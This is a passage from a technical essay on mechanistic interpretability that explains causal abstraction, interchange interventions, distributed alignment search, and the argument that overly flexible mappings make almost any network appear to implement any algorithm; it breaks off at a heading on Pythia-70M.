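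Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this task in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to ask what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do the task after some help with symbols, but pigeons have not shown that they can. Some cognitive scientists argued that the task requires a symbolic program and that neural networks would fail on new items. Networks with ordinary training have since learned the task and handled new items, but their success doesn't show how they do it.

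The obvious algorithm has two intermediate yes/no variables. With $A_1$ to $A_4$ for the items, and square brackets that equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise,

$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2].$$

A program that looked up each answer in a table would give the same outputs without computing $B_1$ or $B_2$. To tell whether the network computes them, one has to intervene inside it.

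### When an algorithm is true of a network

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. To make "matching" precise, one needs two translations. The first, $\tau$, turns a full set of activations into values for the algorithm's variables. The second, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ be the network under intervention $i$, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the algorithm, and let Run give the values of all variables. The condition is

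$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ in some chosen set. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and the two routes must agree. Supplying an input counts as an intervention, so the condition includes giving the same answers on ordinary inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that meets this condition. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and its first layer computes

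$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Write $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The second layer's four units hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the output is

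$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1) - 0.99\,d_1 - 0.99\,d_2\big).$$

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". If exactly one pair matches, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If neither matches, the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0.

The two terms with 0.99 are unnecessary when the inputs are 0 and 1. They matter in a larger version in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), where arbitrary numbers encode the items, so two non-matching pairs can differ by different amounts. If one pair differs by 3 and the other by 1, the first two terms add up to 2, which would wrongly mean "no". Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the sum negative, which corrects the answer.

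In the small network, $B_1$ corresponds to the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and equals 1 when their values are equal. $B_2$ corresponds to $h_3$ and $h_4$ in the same way. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

An interchange intervention tests this correspondence by running the network on a base input while setting the units for one variable to the values they take on a source input. If the correspondence holds, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when the same variable is changed in the same way. The table shows an example with base (1, 1, 0, 1) and source (0, 1, 0, 0).

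| | Base | Source | Base with $h_1$, $h_2$ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Second layer | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |
| $B_1$, $B_2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |

The answer is "no" on both inputs. After the swap, the network should treat both pairs as non-matching, so the algorithm predicts "yes", and the network does answer "yes". The patch can't have worked by carrying over the source's answer, since that was "no".

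All 256 combinations of base and source pass this test. The second layer depends on the first only through $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the patch replaces $d_1$ with its source value while leaving $d_2$ unchanged.

The correspondence fails for states that no input produces, such as $h_1$ and $h_2$ both being 1. If someone sets both units to 1 on an input where all four items are the same, the rule "equal units mean a matching pair" predicts "yes". But $d_1$ is now 2, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore leave the translation undefined for values that no input produces, and an interchange intervention never sets the units it patches to such values.

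### Why no group of neurons may match a variable

Training rarely produces such tidy groups. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain the difficulty with a network that computes whether two inputs are both 1:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2, \qquad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

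The network outputs "true" if $o$ is positive, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where $o = 0.08$. The obvious algorithm stores the two inputs as variables $V_1$ and $V_2$ and then checks that both are 1.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $V_1$ should change the answer to "true". If $V_1$ corresponds to $h_1$, the patch raises $h_1$ from −0.34 to 0.60, but $o$ is then −0.26, so the answer is still "false". If $V_1$ corresponds to $h_2$, patching $h_2$ gives an $o$ of −0.86, so the answer is again "false". Patching both units gives "true" but leaves no unit to correspond to $V_2$.

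Each unit holds a mixture of the two inputs, so no choice of units separates them. A change of coordinates does:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2.$$

This rotates the axes by 20 degrees, whose cosine and sine are 0.94 and 0.34. In the new coordinates, $y_1$ equals $x_1$ and $y_2$ equals $x_2$. We can now patch $y_1$ from the source, convert the result back to the original coordinates, $h_1 = 0.60$ and $h_2 = 1.28$, and continue the run. The output is 0.08 and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

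The network was the same in every test, and the first two tests failed only because they patched the wrong coordinates. Training adjusts weights to improve the outputs and does not directly reward keeping a variable in its own neurons. Researchers in the 1980s had observed that trained networks tend to spread information over overlapping sets of units. In a network trained on the two-pair task, Geiger's group found no grouping of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$, but found both variables by rotating the activations in a hidden layer.

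### Learning the rotation

Nobody can guess the right rotation in a layer with hundreds of neurons, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes what the network computes and then looks for where it does so. Methods that learn a dictionary of features, by contrast, start without a proposed algorithm.

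The researcher picks an algorithm, one of its variables $V$, a layer, and a number of dimensions $k$. The search then learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ columns, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The network's own weights stay fixed. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, run the network on both, and save the layer's activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
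2. Replace the part of $h_b$ that lies in the $k$ chosen directions with the corresponding part of $h_s$: $\hat{h} = h_b + R(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$.
3. Continue the base run from $\hat{h}$.
4. Compute $\mathcal{A}_V(b,s)$, the algorithm's answer on $b$ when $V$ has the value it takes on $s$.
5. Adjust $R$ to make the network more likely to give that answer.

If $P_R(\cdot \mid b,s)$ stands for the network's output probabilities after the patch, the search minimises the cross-entropy loss

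$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log P_R\big(\mathcal{A}_V(b,s) \mid b,s\big).$$

When the subspace has one dimension, step 2 is the same patch that produced the disputed directions in GPT-2's MLPs, so the checks for dormant routes apply here too.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the network's answer $\mathcal{N}_R(b,s)$ equals the algorithm's. Over a test set $D$ of input pairs,

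$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \big[\mathcal{N}_R(b,s) = \mathcal{A}_V(b,s)\big].$$

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple feed-forward network until it solved the two-pair task perfectly, then ran the search. The search found an alignment for the two intermediate variables that was 100% accurate. This was at least as good as the best grouping of neurons they could find by brute force.

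The original method still required trying each number of dimensions separately. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removed this step by learning the number as well. It applied the revised method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the simple task of deciding whether a price lay between two others. Alpaca also followed a simple algorithm with interpretable variables.

### A perfect score before the network has computed anything

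Geiger, Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs from it by a single word. If the words are "dog" and "mammal", for example, the first sentence may imply the second. Their algorithm had one yes/no variable for whether the first word entails the second. The search again reached 100%.

But the subspace it found could be split into two parts, each representing the identity of one word. A patch that copies both words lets later layers compute the entailment from them, so the output is the same as if the patch had copied the relation. In the two-pair network, by contrast, the subspaces for $B_1$ and $B_2$ could not be split into representations of the individual items, so that network had computed "same" or "different" as a separate value.

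In an even simpler case from *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer, they searched the running sums at all positions in the prompt for subspaces that held one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. With 256 dimensions, the search for the total scored 100% at every layer. But up to layer 4 the three numbers could be patched separately, which suggests that the model had not begun to add them. A subspace of that size has room for all three numbers, and copying all three changes the output in the same way as copying their total.

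A high score therefore shows that the subspace contains enough information to determine the variable, but the network may not have computed it yet. If patching the separate numbers works at one layer but not at a later one, where patching the total still works, the network has probably added the numbers between those layers. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, only patches for the total still worked by layer 11.

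### One algorithm for some inputs, another for the rest

Between layers 4 and 11, every algorithm except the one for the total had an intermediate score. The partial sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while it processes the second. Pîslar and colleagues ask how to interpret such scores. If 70% of interchange interventions succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or a misleading account of what the network does.

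They propose that the network may be at different stages of the computation for different inputs. They score each algorithm on every pair of inputs, then assign to each algorithm the largest set of inputs on which it reaches a chosen accuracy. Inputs that fit none of them go to the trivial algorithm, which explains nothing because its only intermediate variable is the final answer. They measure the strength of the combined explanation by the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms.

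They tried this on layer 10 of a GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". With a required accuracy of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than half of the 64 possible inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. With a required accuracy of 80%, all the algorithms, single and combined, covered every input.

A combination can't cover fewer inputs than its best member, because the procedure starts with the algorithm that covers the most inputs and only adds to those inputs. The procedure also uses the results of the interventions to decide which algorithm each input is assigned to, so some improvement was to be expected. The gain from 50% to 88% is large, but it would be stronger evidence if a simple rule, such as "inputs that contain 'or'", predicted the assignments. One could then test the rule on inputs that weren't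 used to make the assignments.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) used distributed alignment search to decide between two algorithms that give the same answers to questions such as "What month is six months after August?" It studied Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations for the months form a circle, as do those for the days of the week. The model could therefore plausibly find the answer by moving six steps around the circle from August to February. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February.

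Feucht and colleagues trained separate searches for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month, and did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The best subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. For months, weekdays and hours, patching either the starting value or the number to add at the last token worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while accuracy for the result reached 100% after the layer. One would expect this if the MLP combines the starting value and the number to add.

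Patching from the August question into an addition prompt such as "3 + 5 =" can distinguish the two algorithms. If the model had added the numbers, the patch should make it output 14, but if it had moved around a circle, the patched state would represent "February" or perhaps 2. Patches from month questions produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month. That figure includes answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Patches for the sums 9 and 21 also produced different outputs, although both sums correspond to September. In the other direction, patching from "6 + 8 =" into a month question produced February about as reliably as the unpatched model answers such questions. For weekdays and hours, the success rate was lower but at least 40%.

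The sum is spread over many neurons, but not all of them. The MLP in layer 18 has more than 14,000 neurons, and 28 of them write strongly into the subspace for the sum. Setting those 28 to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others to zero cut it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to the sum, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period together encode the remainder when the sum is divided by that period. For a sum of 22, the neurons with period 2 indicate that it is even, and those with period 10 indicate that it ends in 2. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only the two neurons with period 2, the model shifted some probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Together, these findings show what the neurons do in computing the sum, which a drop in accuracy after zeroing could not show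 by itself.

They could also change the answers to month, weekday and hour questions using directions learned from addition alone, but they had to make the patched signal ten times as strong as the original. They think this suggests that these directions may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. An amplified signal is also more likely to push the network into a state it would not normally reach.

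### When the variable counts as a representation

It is natural to describe the hand-built network as representing whether the items in a pair match. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for saying that a state $R$ represents a property $P$ in a given task:

- Information: $R$ carries information about $P$.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: $R$ can be wrong about $P$.

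The units $h_3$ and $h_4$ meet all three. They are equal exactly when the items in the second pair match, so together they carry the information about whether the items match. The interchange interventions show that later layers use this information. If the items match but an experimenter sets the units to the values for a non-matching pair, the network gives the wrong answer, as one would expect from a system with a false belief about that pair.

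Probing can establish the first condition but not the second. The third is hard to apply to errors that the network makes by itself. Suppose a trained network follows the algorithm except for one pair of different items, which it treats as the same. We can call this a misrepresentation, but we can also write a second algorithm in which $B_2$ equals 1 for matching pairs and for that one exception. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it the network made no mistake. We can only call the answer an error if we prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard think there can be good reasons to prefer it, for example that it predicts more, or that a larger system corrects such answers.

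Llama's wrong answers about months show why it helps to distinguish an internal state from the output. The model often gets "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues patched the internal state from month questions the model had answered wrong into addition prompts, it still produced the correct sum (30 for the October question) 63% of the time. In those cases the internal sum was right, and the model made its error converting it to a month. The sum wasn't necessarily wrong in the other 37%, since the same patch also fails fairly often on questions in general.

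If the search could use any mapping instead of only a rotation, almost any network would appear to implement almost any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a mapping explains more if it helps predict what the network does on new inputs. For example, a network that represents sameness in general should still succeed when arrows replace the shapes, provided it can tell the arrows apart. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear mappings helped predict whether models would succeed on altered tasks, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

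### What an accuracy score supports

How good an accuracy of 90% is depends on how often the patch should have changed the answer. In the two-pair task, changing $B_1$ always changes the answer, so a patch that does nothing is right exactly when the base and the source have the same $B_1$. If the items are drawn at random from three shapes, this happens 5/9 of the time, and the patch scores 56%. With a hundred shapes, almost no pair matches by chance, and the same patch scores 98%. Choosing inputs so that half of the pairs match lowers its score to 50%.

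*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, by Asiaee (2026), makes this dependence explicit. A score is an estimate of an average over two distributions that the researcher chooses, one for the inputs and one for the interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws them independently, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

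$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests. A margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. The bound is conservative because it holds for any score between 0 and 1. If each result is either right or wrong, an exact calculation can be used instead, and 738 successes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 0.5% with the same confidence.

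The bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee gives intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest of these widens the margin after 738 tests from 0.05 to 0.11. A more elaborate version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in Asiaee's experiments it needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest.

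The choice of interventions can matter far more than the number of tests. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then merged one of its layers from 512 units down to 256 and used the smaller network as the proposed explanation of the larger one. Each test swapped a random selection of the 256 values between two images, in both networks, and checked whether their answers agreed. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the networks agreed 98.4% of the time. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 55.9% of the time. Each figure measures the explanation's accuracy at that swap probability, not in general.

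The result also depends on whether an intervention restores or removes a component. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the three name-mover heads in runs on altered prompts and needed only 110 tests to certify that this recovered, on average, at least 90% of the original preference for the right name. But removing the same three heads barely lowers that preference, because backup heads take over.

Asiaee points out that certification concerns how well one has estimated a score, and that a well-estimated score can still belong to the wrong explanation. The entailment model scored 100% on its test, yet its subspace held two separate words, and no number of further tests of the same kind would have revealed this.

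## Untrained networks that pass the test for an algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables only in rotated versions of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction contains no such limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation between network and algorithm can be any invertible function, almost any network that performs a task matches almost any algorithm for that task. In their experiments, language models with random weights also got perfect scores for matching an algorithm, even though they can't do the task.

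### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers every algorithm that gives the right answers for a task. It rests on five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
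- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

Large networks probably come close to meeting the middle three conditions. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second with probability 1, if we ignore rounding.

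The two-pair task shows how the proof works. If the four items are each 0 or 1, there are 16 inputs, which we can number by reading them as binary. The input (1, 1, 0, 1) is number 13, and (0, 1, 0, 0) is number 4. Because every input has its own activations, the translation can turn the activations for input 13 into the code (13, 13), those for input 4 into (4, 4), and so on. We can then use the first coordinate to stand for $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and the second for $B_2$. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines its variable.

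Swapping $B_1$ from input 4 into a run on input 13 gives the code (4, 13). No input has this code, so the activations it translates back into can be chosen freely. The first pair of input 4 doesn't match, and neither does the second pair of input 13, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". The proof therefore uses activations from which the later layers output "yes". The third assumption guarantees that some exist. Small changes to them don't change the output, so there are enough to give every new code its own activations.

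All of the comparison between the pairs thus happens in the translation. It has to contain the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, and the network only has to turn the chosen activations into "yes" or "no". No input produces these patched activations, but the proof allows them to be arbitrarily close to natural ones that lead to the same answer. Measuring how far a patch falls outside the natural range would therefore not reveal that the translation made the comparison.

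### Perfect scores with random weights

A mapping that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained three types to test this. The identity mapping assigns each variable to a group of neurons. The linear mapping rotates the layer's activations first, as the original alignment search does. The nonlinear mapping is a small invertible neural network called a RevNet, which can represent more complicated functions as its size grows.

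The first network tested had three layers of 16 units and solved the two-pair task almost perfectly. With the linear mapping, accuracy for the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ fell substantially in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network holds those variables. That evidence disappeared with the nonlinear mapping, because accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. Even before the network was trained, the most complex mapping scored over 80% in the first layer.

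Another algorithm, which stores only a copy of the first item, scored about 50% with every mapping, which is roughly chance. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear mapping on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those same examples. It never scored above 55% with its usual 1.28 million training examples. They conclude that the RevNet was too small for the complicated function described in the proof.

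The language models were four members of the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their task was to continue a text that mentions two names and then repeats one, by choosing the other. The algorithm had one yes/no variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first one. In "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the repeated name is the second, so the answer is "Juana". Only the two larger models learned the task, but all four scored 100% on the test for the algorithm when their weights were random and the mapping was nonlinear.

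The largest model started to learn the task at about step 3,000 of its training. How early the algorithm appeared to fit depended on the mapping:

| Mapping | When accuracy was close to perfect |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Almost throughout, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Only later in training |
| Linear | Only once the model was fully trained |

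The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it does not cover the results for untrained models. The proof needs this assumption for runs in which a swap changes nothing, because the network must then find the answer by itself. Interchange intervention accuracy, however, counts patched runs, in which the mapping can supply the answer.

### The rock that computes

Philosophers encountered this problem long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) traces it to an early proposal by Hilary Putnam. In a simple version of the proposal, a physical system performs a computation if one can map its states onto the computation's states so that they occur in the right order.

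The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from $T$ to $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. If $T$ and $T+2$ stand for 0, and $T+1$ and $T+3$ stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, as does a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, under a definition this loose, every physical system runs every program. This is called a triviality argument because we learn nothing about a system from a description that fits every system.

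David Chalmers replied that the physical states must also have the right causal structure. The rock fails this test because the sun causes its warming, and in the evening $T$ would not lead to $T+1$. Chalmers also required each component of the computation to correspond to a separate physical part.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Unlike the rock's mapping, its mappings correctly predict the results of interventions. They avoid Chalmers's second requirement, because each variable has its own coordinate only after the translation, and each coordinate depends on the whole layer. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons would rule these mappings out. But a rotation also mixes neurons, so the same rule would exclude the variables that alignment search finds in trained networks.

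### 45,543 explanations of one small network

Many explanations meet the usual criteria even without elaborate mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues counted these explanations in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

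They first found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers when run alone. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings on average, for a total of 45,543. There are so many because the same activations can fit different gates, depending on which values count as "true". Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If anything above 0.5 counts as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If the cut-off is 1.5, it computes "A and B".

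Next they started with two algorithms for "exclusive or". One computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". Both could be mapped onto the network so that they passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 such mappings in total.

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to explanations. Here neither the algorithm nor its location is identifiable. Uncertainty about location is the lesser problem, because a network can carry the same information in two places, in which case both locations are correct. Uncertainty about the algorithm leaves unclear what a state represents. If these criteria allow the same neuron to stand for either "A or B" or "A and B", they can't determine which one it contributes to the answer.

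The total of 45,543 overstates the variety of explanations, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately and one of the 85 circuits is the whole network. The task also has only four inputs, apart from some random noise, so the tests rule out few explanations. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run the full count on a language model, so how far the problem extends there is unknown.

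### Two variables that always agree

The forum post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a case in which a perfect match identifies the wrong cause. A network has two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. It copies $X_1$ to an intermediate variable, $X_3$, and copies $X_3$ to the output, $X_5$. $X_2$ has no effect on the output. In every test, the inputs are both 0 or both 1.

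The proposed algorithm copies $Y_1$ to $Y_2$, then $Y_2$ to $Y_3$. Suppose a researcher correctly matches $Y_2$ to $X_3$ and $Y_3$ to $X_5$, but wrongly matches $Y_1$ to $X_2$.

| $X_1$, $X_2$ | Intervention | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | $X_3$ set to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | $X_3$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 (never tested) | none | 1 | 0 |
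| 0, 1 (never tested) | none | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm passes all the tests, and yet it implies that $X_2$ causes the output.

These tests vary $X_2$ only together with $X_1$, and the output changes through $X_1$, which violates Woodward's condition M2. A proper intervention would change $X_2$ alone, and the output would stay the same. But that would create a combination that never occurs in the data, so a researcher who accepts only natural states couldn't use it. Variables in real datasets can also be perfectly correlated, as landmark and language are if all the prompts about the Louvre are in French and all those about the Colosseum are in Italian.

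One commenter suggested that an explanation should state the conditions under which it holds, in this case $X_1 = X_2$. The post's author replied that this makes the predictions correct but leaves the mechanism wrong. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, another forum post, illustrates the distinction with Quicksort and Mergesort, which produce the same sorted list from any given input but use different steps.

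### Restricting the mapping

The simplest defence is to allow only linear mappings. An example from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows what this rules out. A circuit for the two-pair task has two intermediate units. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer (1 for "yes"), computed from all four items at once. The circuit never compares the second pair by itself. But a nonlinear mapping can define $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$, so that $B_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. For instance, if the first pair matches and the answer is "no", the second pair can't match.

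Suppose $B_1$ is 1 and $B_2$ is 0, so that $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$. To switch $B_1$ to 0 while keeping $B_2$, the intervention sets $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. The answer changes to "yes", as the algorithm predicts, but only because the intervention wrote "yes" into the unit that holds the answer. A rotation couldn't do this, because it can only set $D_2$ to a weighted sum of the two units' values on the two runs, and no weighted sum with a cut-off reproduces the algorithm's answers.

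A few networks store some variables nonlinearly, and for them the limit to linear mappings would be a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, where a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the position. In 2025 they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Even a linear mapping can supply part of the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher accuracy with a linear mapping than the model achieved on its own, and Makelov's group had earlier found effective directions in an MLP with random weights.

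Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow any mapping, they have no principled way to weigh its accuracy against its complexity.

One could penalise complexity by preferring the simplest mapping that reaches a given accuracy. In the largest Pythia model, that mapping became simpler as training went on, as one would expect if the model was gradually acquiring the variable. But it is hard to decide how large the penalty should be. Researchers who worked on probes argued over the same trade-off for years and never settled it, though they proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise or how many bits it takes to describe one. A partial remedy is to run the same mapping on an untrained copy of the network and count only how much better the trained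 network scores. By that standard, the eight-layer mapping's perfect score is no evidence that the trained model follows the algorithm.

### New names and new shapes

Testing on unfamiliar inputs works better. In the main experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex mappings failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear mapping was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well. Apparently, the mapping for the untrained model was fitted to particular names, while the one for the trained model relied on something that applies to names in general.

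However, new inputs help only if they break the correlations that let the wrong explanation pass. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ agree in the new data too, it passes again. A comment on the forum post points out that, for any explanation and any finite set of tested inputs, one can construct a network that fits the explanation on all of them but not on the next one. Outputs on new lists also wouldn't distinguish Quicksort from Mergesort, so researchers need to intervene on the intermediate steps as well.

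Perhaps, then, several explanations can be correct. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation only needs to predict and control the network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations and that how well a proposed explanation fits a network is well defined. Even if it is, several explanations could tie for the best fit.

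Causal claims are relative to a choice of variables, so it is reasonable to accept several descriptions that differ only in that choice. Accepting several descriptions doesn't help with the puzzle, because changing $X_2$ alone would show that one of the two is false. It also doesn't explain why we should reject the algorithm for the untrained model, which met the usual standard perfectly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think prediction should decide whether a network implements an algorithm. They accept much of the triviality result and even see something positive in it. If a network solves a task, the theorem gives a method for controlling it through concepts such as "same shape", although the method may be too complicated to carry out. If they only had to explain one precisely specified behaviour, they would be inclined to say that the network implements every algorithm that can be mapped onto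 it.

But researchers see only a sample of what a system does, and usually want to predict what it will do next. When arrows replace the shapes in the two-pair task, a system that worked like the circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ would have no separate comparison of the second pair to reuse. A mapping is useful for such predictions if the system itself applies the mapping's variables to new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that this may justify restricting mappings to linear ones for neural networks, while brains may need a different restriction.

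This reply is the best one because it gives a reason to reject the mappings for untrained models and a way to detect them. Someone must still decide which new inputs count as the same task. Successful prediction also supports only a claim about how the network generally works, not about how it reached its answer on a particular run.

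## Continuing a list and planning a rhyme: chains of causes

To explain how a network reached a particular answer, researchers usually need to trace a chain of causes from the input, through a series of internal states, to the output. The chain is easier to follow if each state stands for one thing. Single neurons often don't, so many researchers build chains from learned features instead.

### Learned features in place of neurons

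A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. We can't tell from this neuron's activity alone which of the two the network had detected.

The leading explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts, for example, if each concept has its own direction in the plane of the two activations, 120 degrees from the others. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along each of the other two gives −0.5, which a threshold at zero removes. When two concepts are present at strength 1, each measures only 0.5. The arrangement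 works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but neither neuron stands for a single concept.

Cammarata thinks the field misread the evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron responses had one main function, and another 7% had two related ones. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that develop new responses from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If this is right, researchers may be able to build causal chains from neurons, but the two studies below used features.

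A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ belongs to one feature, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises active features, so nearly all the $a_i$ are zero on any given token. There can be many more features than neurons. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder works similarly, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. Both methods leave an error, which is whatever the features miss.

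### The succession feature in Pythia-70M

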